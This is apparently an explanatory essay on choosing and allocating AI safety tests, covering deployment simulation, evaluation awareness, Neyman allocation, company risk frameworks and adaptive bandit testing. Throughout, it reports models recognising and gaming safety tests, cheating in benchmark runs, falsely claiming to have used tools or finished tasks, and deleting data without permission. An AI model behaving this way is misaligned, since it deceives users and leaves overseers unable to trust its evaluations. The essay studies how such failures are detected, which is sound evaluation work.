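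The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but they did not for the failures with the largest forecast errors. The conversations were a fair sample, but the simulated environment differed from the real product. If the environment had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed.

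OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens 200 times in 100,000 replies from one that happens 20 times, but not to decide on a release when the forecast is close to the company's threshold. The occasional 21-fold error also makes any single reassuring forecast hard to trust.

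Calculator hacking is also the only evidence on whether the audit can find new failures. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before release. But it was a fairly common failure, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran this test.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and evaluators can't test an unreleased model on live systems that it could damage. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with a coding agent. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network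 services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Public chat data

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records. The best substitute so far is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of recent traffic, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat to predict which of two models had the lower failure rate gave the right answer 64% of the time, not much better than chance.

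Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure, with about 100,000 conversations. Nearly all the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the average error was roughly threefold, which is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two to three years old. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

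Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. They compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also shows up under pressure. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, and provide little evidence about the rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is right, cheap ordinary prompts could replace Petri for ranking models, but neither would be good evidence about the worst failures.

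### When the model recognises the test

Tests drawn from real use are also hard for models to recognise as tests. Evaluation awareness can waste a limited budget, because if a model behaves well in a thousand tests because it recognised each of them, the evaluator has learned little more than that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model never fails, a 40% chance that it fails 5% of the time everywhere, and a 10% chance that it fails 5% of the time in real use but never in a test. A model that failed 5% of the time everywhere would have only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred runs in a row. So after a hundred clean runs, the evaluator can nearly rule out the second possibility, and the chance that the model fails in real use drops from 50% to 17%. Ten thousand more clean runs would leave it at 17%. The money would be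 better spent on tests that the model can't recognise.

Tests become less informative even if a model recognises only some of them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests by AISI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. If a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 200 of a thousand runs without a failure would be evidence about real use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate would then be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The evaluator couldn't pick out those 200 runs, because Opus 4.6 said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the independent evaluator Apollo Research examined early versions of the same model and doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment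 without substantial further experiments.

Newer models show even more suspicion of being tested. In one pre-release test from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a summary in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It did not necessarily conclude in all of those runs that it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

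It is less clear what models do with this knowledge. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. It linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

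In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which reversed direction depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. So a model that misjudges the purpose of a test may look less safe than it is.

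A small experiment points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and its author calls the results tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. Either way, an evaluator can't simply correct a failure rate for evaluation awareness, because the size and even the sign of the correction vary from model to model.

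Replayed conversations avoid much of the problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it might be checked or graded, and found them in 62% of runs in tests for scheming, 76% in tests for cheating, and about 0.1% of both real and simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a more suspicious one might notice flaws in the simulation that GPT-5.2 missed, particularly in simulated tools.

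### What past conversations leave out

Rare failures seldom appear in a random sample of real use. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Assuming their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. A failure just below that threshold would still happen almost 30 times a day in a product with a million conversations a day. Among failures that evaluators already track, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure those that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Estimating how often rarer failures occur requires ways of forecasting beyond the sample.

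Past conversations also come from people using an older model. A more capable model attracts new uses, and new tools create situations that no old conversation contains, however large the sample. Even without a new model, use changes from week to week. For the typical failure in the study, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing on the most recent traffic, which reduces the problem but doesn't cover features that haven't been released yet.

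Determined misusers are probably missing as well. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to keep the conversation out of OpenAI's research data, and the study excluded temporary chats and users who had opted out. An attacker also rewords a refused request until something works, while the simulation generates only one reply to a message written for a different model. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

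If some failures are much more severe than others, even a perfect sample of future use would spread the runs badly. For the invented assistant in the table of expected harm, a sample of 10,000 runs drawn in proportion to use would include about 2,000 that involve a user's bad plan, and the model would praise the plan in about 100 of them. In about 500 runs, the model could falsely report that a tool had run, and it would do so in about five. It could delete data without permission in only about ten runs, and the chance of seeing even one deletion would be 1%, although deletions do as much harm each day as false reports.

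## The case for testing the most harmful behaviours first

If one behaviour gets ten runs and another that does as much harm gets 500, an evaluator may think ten is too few. The evaluator can allocate runs according to the harm at stake rather than how often a situation comes up. People run safety tests so that somebody can fix a fault, add a safeguard or hold back a release. On this view, the value of a run is the amount of harm it could help prevent.

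"Most harmful" can mean the most severe or the highest in expected harm. In the table of expected harm, deleting data has by far the highest severity, but praising bad plans does twice as much harm a day because it happens so often. Expected harm is the better measure of how much a behaviour matters, but it is an imperfect guide to which behaviours are worth testing.

### Tests that can't change a decision

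In decision theory, the value of information, such as a test result, is how much it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if they made the best use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses this definition to measure the value of an AI's advice to a person. By the same definition, a test that can't change any decision has no value, no matter how harmful the behaviour it tests for.

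Suppose a company is worried about two behaviours. It could add a safeguard against either one, which would remove the harm completely but make the product less useful. The figures are invented, and harm and lost usefulness are in the same units.

| | Destroying a customer's records | Giving wrong advice about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the fault | 10% | 20% |
| Harm if it has the fault and no safeguard | 100,000 | 10,000 |
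| Expected harm without a safeguard | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss without a test | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss with a perfect test | 20 | 400 |
| Value of the test | 180 | 1,600 |

Destroying records has five times the expected harm of the refund advice, but testing for it is worth only about a ninth as much. The safeguard against destroying records is so cheap that the company should add it without testing. A test is very useful for the refund advice because the company doesn't know whether that safeguard is worth its cost. If the law required the safeguard against destroying records, testing for that fault would have no value for this decision.

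Something similar happens with real safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against users who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. Another test showing that a new model could help such users wouldn't change that plan, but a test of whether users can get around the protections might lead to better ones.

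A test also has little value if nobody has time to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which the company received evaluation findings every fortnight for five months but changed its production system only three times. The company probably received findings faster than it could fix the problems, although bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

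*From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in a decision. Developers may use a poor score on a debugging task only to improve a coding agent, while a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch.

This advice would rule out some useful tests if evaluators applied it too strictly. They can't list every decision in advance, and a surprising result may force a decision that nobody expected. Customers, regulators and the developers of later models may also act on a result that the company ignores.

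### Neyman allocation

Evaluators can use both expected harm and the value of information to help choose which behaviours to test. If they want to estimate the total expected harm, they can also use statistics to calculate the best number of runs for each behaviour.

Let p be a behaviour's failure rate and w its exposure multiplied by its severity, so that its expected harm is w × p. The evaluator makes n runs on the behaviour and uses the share that fail as the estimate of p. If the runs are independent, the variance of the estimated total is

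variance = Σ w² p(1 − p) / n, summed over all behaviours

One more run on a behaviour reduces its term in this sum by

w² p(1 − p) / [n(n + 1)]

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always giving the next run to the behaviour with the largest reduction produces the best possible split. At the end, moving a run from one behaviour to another no longer helps, so the reductions must be nearly equal. When n is large, n(n + 1) is almost n², which means that w² p(1 − p) / n² is about the same for every behaviour. Taking square roots gives

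n ∝ w √(p(1 − p))

This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The table applies it to 1,000 runs, using the failure rates of the three behaviours in the table of expected harm, but with rounder numbers for the weights.

| Behaviour | p | w | Expected harm | w √(p(1 − p)) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a bad plan | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 50 |
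| False tool report | 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 227 |
| Deleting data | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 | 3.16 | 723 |

Deletions and false reports do equal harm in total, but deletions get three times as many test runs. Deletions are rarer, and each one does ten times as much harm as a false report, so chance has a larger effect on the estimate of their total harm.

With this split, the estimate of total harm has a standard error of 0.138. An equal split, with 333 runs for each behaviour, has a standard error of 0.182 and would need about 1,730 runs in total to match that. The true total harm is only 0.25, so even the best split of 1,000 runs gives a very rough estimate.

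If tests differ in cost, the evaluator should also divide each behaviour's share of the runs by the square root of the cost of one run. A test that costs 100 times as much as the others then gets a tenth as many runs, relative to them, as it would if all tests cost the same.

The gain is smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where every question carries the same weight. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups exam questions by how uncertain a small model is about them, then uses the groups to decide how many questions of each kind to give a larger model. The mean squared error was about 84% of that from simple random sampling. Splitting the tests equally between the groups, regardless of how much the answers vary, gave about 91%.

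### When the guesses are wrong

The formula requires the failure rates, which the tests are meant to measure. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the model deletes data in only 0.001% of cases, a hundredth of the true rate. The formula then assigns about 207 runs to deletion instead of 723, and most of the freed runs go to testing for false tool reports. The chance of seeing at least one deletion falls from 51% to 19%, and the standard error rises to 0.224, which is higher than with an equal split.

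The evaluator may not notice the mistake either. There is an 81% chance that all 207 runs will be clean, which would seem to confirm the low guess.

Smaller errors matter much less, because the formula uses the square root of the failure rate. If the guessed rate for deletion is ten times too high or too low, the standard error rises by only 14%. So the method works fairly well if the evaluator knows each rate to within a factor of ten, but it can perform badly when the evaluator has no idea how rare a failure is.

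*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a pilot that runs every question a few times, estimates how much the results vary, and uses those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. Taking the estimates at face value is dangerous when failures are rare. Ten runs of the deletion test would all be clean 99% of the time. The estimated failure rate would then be zero, and the allocation formula would give the most severe behaviour no further runs.

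*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this problem by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot. Ten runs without a failure then give an estimated failure rate of 4.5% instead of zero. In the example, all three pilots would have no failures about 54% of the time. The three estimated rates would then be equal, so the formula would divide the remaining 970 runs in proportion to w. Deletion would end up with about 884 runs, and the standard error would be only 12% above the best possible. An evaluator who knows nothing about failure rates can therefore start by dividing the runs according to severity times exposure.

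Experiments confirm that small pilots can give misleading estimates. Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that ignored uncertainty in the pilot's estimates could have more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation. Their method, which accounts for this uncertainty, reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation on a dataset of real online comments. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal allocation.

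### Severe risks in company frameworks

Better pilot tests don't help set the weights, because these depend on judgements about severity. AI companies make many of these judgements in their safety frameworks, which list the risks that a company considers most severe and describe what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. The frameworks determine which dangers get a dedicated assessment, though they don't set a testing budget.

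Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers risks from misuse, misaligned models and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, divides risks into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to count as a relevant risk.

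| Company | Severe risks on its list | How it chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Judges which catastrophic risks have the highest priority |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Uses its own risk lists and experts, and outside research |
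| OpenAI | Biological weapons; cyber attacks; automated AI research | Requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible |

The lists overlap a good deal, but well-informed companies still disagree about which harms come first. Manipulation is on Google DeepMind's list but not on Anthropic's. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that Anthropic removed cyber attacks from its policy in February 2026. The company still tests for them, but no test result would commit it to adding safeguards, so the tests have a lower value of information than they would with such a commitment.

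All three lists leave out behaviours that do a little harm very often. Praising bad plans, for example, would not qualify as a catastrophic risk. The companies deal with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic mentions its usage policy and its research on effects on society, and Google has other responsibility practices. So the frameworks show which harms get formal thresholds, but not how each company divides its whole testing budget.

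OpenAI's criteria exclude some serious harms as well as minor ones. A risk must be measurable to qualify, which rules out serious dangers that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI can partly address this by putting such a danger in a Research Category and working on better ways to measure it. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible could also exclude harms that build up slowly.

The companies mostly make these choices themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic publishes risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report*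 (2026) claims that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which means the company that listed the ways a model could cause catastrophe also judges whether the list is good enough.

OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had left other tool-using runs unmonitored. After a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, it extended the monitoring to every tool-using evaluation and reinforcement-learning run for models above a set level of capability. The wider monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI doesn't say whether this monitoring would have prevented the incident, and monitoring isn't the same as testing, but the case shows that a company may revise its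 view of where the danger lies only after something goes wrong.

### Risk selection under the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies less freedom to choose. Signing it is one way for an AI company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a company about to release a powerful model must identify the systemic risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the process.

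ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that companies compile the list of risks from broad types in an appendix to the code. These are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The code also names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

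The code's starting list is therefore broader than the list in any of the three company frameworks. A company can't leave out manipulation or cyber attacks just because its own framework does. But the company still judges which further risks are serious enough to include, and how much risk is acceptable. The code also calls for independent evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

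### Quantitative risk models

A newer approach is to estimate the weights with explicit risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the frequency of the triggering events, times the probability that the whole chain of events follows, times the resulting harm. This is close to exposure times failure rate times severity.

1. Choose scenarios that represent the larger risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
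2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI could add, such as scores on a hacking benchmark.
5. Ask experts how much each score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range for the total damage.

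The experts give a range and a most likely value for each quantity, then revise their answers after discussion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method in nine models of cyber attacks, with both human experts and language models acting as experts.

Models that estimate the damage an AI system could cause can help evaluators decide what to test, because they show which uncertain quantity most affects the estimate. If the estimated damage depends mostly on whether an AI agent can move through a company's network undetected, that ability is a good one to test next.

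The models' inputs are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues base their model on an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, a thirtieth as much. The researchers treat reported losses as a lower bound and describe the other values in their model as their own illustrative assumptions. Under Neyman allocation, reducing deletion's weight in the example by a factor of 30, from 100 to 3.3, would cut its share from 723 runs to about 80.

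Researchers who tried to model biological risk concluded that there was too little evidence for any numerical estimate. This is a problem for choosing tests by severity, because some of the most serious harms are also the hardest to quantify.

Exposure also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through the company's servers, less than 1 when only approved users have access, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The same failure can therefore justify more test runs in a downloadable model than in a restricted one.

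Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up through many small effects, such as disruption of the labour market, so slow harms are again left out. The main advantage of a risk model over an unexplained priority list is that critics can see each assumption and replace the ones they disagree with.

### Neglected behaviours

Outside researchers have a further reason to depart from the companies' priorities, because they add little by running a test that the developer would have run anyway. Suppose acting on the results of one test would prevent 1,000 units of harm, but the developer has a 90% chance of running it without help. An outside group that runs this test prevents 100 units on average. Acting on the results of a second test would prevent only 300 units, but the developer has a 10% chance of running it, so the group would prevent 270 units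 on average by choosing the second test.

This argument favours testing behaviours that developers have little commercial reason to measure. Companies already want to know how well their models write code, and better measurements of ability also help them build more capable models. They have less reason to measure flattery, which may keep users coming back even when it is bad for them. A tendency to seek power could matter a great deal in the long run but has little to do with this year's revenue. Publishing measurements could also change companies' incentives, since none wants its model to be ranked the most flattering.

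There are good objections to favouring behaviours that developers seem to neglect. A developer with no reason to measure a behaviour may also have no reason to fix it, in which case testing it prevents no harm unless customers, regulators or the press respond. Outsiders can't see most private testing, so a behaviour that looks neglected may already have been tested. Repeating a company's tests can also be worthwhile when the public would otherwise have to take the company's word about a severe risk.

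A behaviour deserves higher priority if few people are testing it, but harm should still be the basis for choosing. Nobody may be testing whether a model overuses semicolons, but such a test would be a poor use of a safety budget because the behaviour does so little harm.

### Subjective weights and equal weights

The most common objection to testing the most harmful behaviours first is that severity scores are subjective. People disagree, for example, about how many false reports are as bad as one deletion. An evaluator might prefer to avoid this disagreement by giving every behaviour the same weight.

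Giving every behaviour equal weight assumes that a flattering reply is as bad as the loss of a customer's files, which almost nobody believes. Testing in proportion to use also assumes that every failure is equally bad. With equal weights, the share of testing each kind of behaviour gets depends on how the list is divided. If a list has one entry for deleting files and ten for different kinds of rudeness, rudeness gets ten times as many runs.

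Disagreement about severity often doesn't change which behaviour gets the most runs. In the three-behaviour example, deletion gets the most at any weight above about 31, so people who weight it at 50 and 200 would both give it the largest share (57% and 84%). Evaluators can check whether a disagreement matters by repeating the calculation with the highest and lowest weights that anyone seriously defends. As with harm-weighted coverage, rough weights are often good enough to choose the first test. They are less reliable when a behaviour's average severity depends on a few extreme cases.

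The objection is more serious when the people who set the weights have an interest in the result. A company could give a low severity score to any behaviour that would embarrass it, and then seldom test for it. Equal weights are harder to manipulate, although a company could still manipulate the list of behaviours. If companies published their weights before testing, outsiders could challenge scores that looked too low and recalculate the priorities with their own scores.

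## The case for letting results decide the next test

Weights that a company publishes before testing can reflect only what people believed before the first run. After some testing, one behaviour may have passed 20 runs in a row while another has failed three out of five, but under a fixed plan both keep their original share of the budget. In adaptive testing, the evaluator uses earlier results to choose the next test.

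The best adaptive plan can't be worse than the best fixed plan, because an evaluator who can react to results can also ignore them. It can be much better. The earlier example had 2,000 runs and 100 behaviours, five of which fail 20% of the time. If the other 95 never fail, running every behaviour 20 times would expose 4.9 of the five on average, but each failure rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The evaluator could instead run every behaviour ten times and use the remaining 1,000 runs only on those that failed. That would expose 4.5 of the five on average and give each of them more than 200 further runs, cutting the margin to about 5 points.

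The pilot for Neyman allocation was also a two-stage plan, but it was meant to estimate total harm, whereas most adaptive methods for AI testing are designed to find failures.

### Multi-armed bandits and Thompson sampling

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler can't put a coin spent on trying a new machine into the best machine found so far. In testing, each scenario corresponds to a machine and each failure to a payout.

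Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a popular way to choose the next test. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. This is usually a Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). An untested scenario starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The evaluator then repeats four steps.

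1. Draw one failure rate at random from each scenario's distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the severity of a failure in that scenario.
3. Run the scenario with the largest product.
4. If the run fails, add 1 to that scenario's a. If it passes, add 1 to its b.

Suppose an airline's assistant has had four runs in each of two scenarios.

| Scenario | Severity | Results so far | Distribution | Mean failure rate |
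|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a flight | 1 | 3 failures, 1 pass | Beta(4, 2) | 67% |
| Cancelling a booking | 5 | 0 failures, 4 passes | Beta(1, 5) | 17% |

If both failures were equally severe, cancellation would have only a 2.4% chance of getting the next run. With severities of 1 and 5, its chance is 50%. If it gets the run and passes again, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 6) and its chance falls to 43%.

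The random draw in the first step keeps the evaluator from giving up on a scenario too soon. After a few runs the distribution is still wide, so a scenario that has never produced a failure will sometimes get a high draw and be run again. As results accumulate, the distribution narrows and this happens less often.

### The airline experiment

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared adaptive and fixed plans on 70 airline scenarios. Fifty came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, and the researchers added 20 of their own. GPT-4o, now an old model, played both the agent and the customer. The researchers ran each scenario 6 to 17 times, for a total of 824 runs.

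They gave each scenario an impact score for how severe a failure would be. A scenario scored 5 if it called for an irreversible action, 4 if it involved a change that needed payment or confirmation, 3 if it involved any other change, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up.

The researchers then replayed the recorded runs. Whenever a plan chose a scenario, it received the next recorded result for that scenario. They did this 30 times, shuffling the results each time but giving every plan the same order. A plan's score was the total impact of the failures it found, as a percentage of the score of an "oracle" that had access to all the results in advance.

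| How the plan chooses | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each scenario in turn (uniform) | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario descriptions | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

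The last plan also used 17 facts about each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to predict failure rates for untested scenarios. At 50 runs, it had the highest score, more than three times that of uniform testing.

A simple rule achieved most of that gain. It chose tests by multiplying impact by the failure rate so far, but chose at random one time in ten. This reached 82% at 50 runs. Using the scenario descriptions improved on plain Thompson sampling only up to 100 runs. Thompson sampling clearly beat the simpler rule at 300 and 500 runs, probably because the simpler rule kept making a tenth of its choices at random no matter how many results it had. The advantage over uniform testing shrank with larger budgets because the adaptive plans were running out of recorded failures to find.

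Uniform testing used 34% of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 2.8% for the best adaptive plan. The study's cost figures imply that about 44 of the adaptive plan's 50 runs failed, twice as many as the roughly 22 under uniform testing. The adaptive plan's failures were also more severe, with an average impact of about 4.9 compared with 2.9.

An agent that fails in more than 40% of ordinary runs produces many failures that an adaptive plan can use to choose the next test. If it failed in 0.1% of runs, like the deletions in the table of expected harm, 50 runs would show no failures 95% of the time, and the plan could use only the severity scores. The experiment is good evidence for adaptive testing of unreliable agents on a small budget, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

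### Counting the same failure twice

The airline score also counts every repeat of a failure as a new find. If one scenario with an impact of 5 always failed, a plan that ran it 50 times would get the highest possible score, 250, for finding a single problem. The recorded data rule this out because they contain at most 17 runs per scenario, but the oracle's 50 failures could still have come from as few as three scenarios.

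Uniform testing might even have found more distinct failures than the adaptive plan. It went through the scenarios in turn, so its 22 or so failures each came from a different scenario. The adaptive plan's 44 failures may have come from more scenarios than that or from far fewer, but the study didn't measure how many. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

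A few repeats are useful, because engineers need to know whether they can reproduce a failure before they try to fix it. But an evaluator who wants a list of problems should use a score that counts only new ones. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, designed a bandit method of this kind for power grids, where operators have a few minutes to find the dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. Their method chooses among several sources of test cases. It estimates the chance that a source's next case will reveal a new danger as

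(dangers seen exactly once) / (cases drawn from that source)

and adds a bonus for sources that it has used less.

Suppose an evaluator has two programs that write test prompts and has drawn 40 prompts from each. The first program's prompts caused eight different failures, once each. Every prompt from the second caused a failure, but always one of the same two. Ordinary Thompson sampling would strongly favour the second program because its prompts cause failures more often. The method of Bubeck and colleagues would favour the first because it estimates the chance of a new failure at 8/40, or 20%, compared with zero for the second. They proved that the method finds new failures as fast as an oracle would when the sources are very large, don't overlap and draw their cases evenly.

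An evaluator can also give partial credit for repeated findings. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) describes a method that gives less credit to each further find of the same kind and lets the user adjust the balance between the number of finds and their variety.

### Searching for failures

A bandit method can only choose among the scenarios or sources it has. In adversarial search, the tester also constructs new situations that are likely to make the system fail. Anthropic's Petri does this with language models, but engineers used the approach earlier on aircraft and cars.

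In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. A learning algorithm controlled the surroundings in a flight simulator and looked for ways to bring two or three aircraft dangerously close together. The algorithm's reward depends on both whether a failure happens and how likely the events leading to it are (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020).

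Likelihood matters because a tester with full control of the surroundings can nearly always cause a failure. For example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment. A collision that requires ten independent events, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about one in 1,000. A collision that requires a one-in-a-million swerve is about a thousand times less likely, so engineers should usually fix the first problem before the second.

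Lee and colleagues also ran the new system and its predecessor side by side and searched for situations in which only the new one failed. The same comparison would be useful to an AI company replacing one model with another. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found failures that were more likely to occur when it used deep reinforcement learning instead of the earlier search algorithm. But the method needs a model of how likely each event is, and chatbot testers rarely have one for what users will type.

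Rare failures are harder to search for, because the search gets no useful feedback until something goes wrong. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by learning from weaker versions of the same system. They trained one agent to drive a simulated car and another to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. Both agents failed often early in training, and the researchers used those failures to train a model to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They then tested the finished agents on the conditions with the highest predicted risk.

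In the median case, this method found a failure with 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a random tester would have needed over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent's entire training. Finding one fall took about six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with three days for random testing.

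The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. A simpler approach is to retry every starting condition that caused a failure in training. This once found no failures on the humanoid even though some remained, probably because the agent had learned to handle those particular conditions. An AI company that only repeats the tests its last model failed could miss remaining failures in the same way.

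### Rewarding variety

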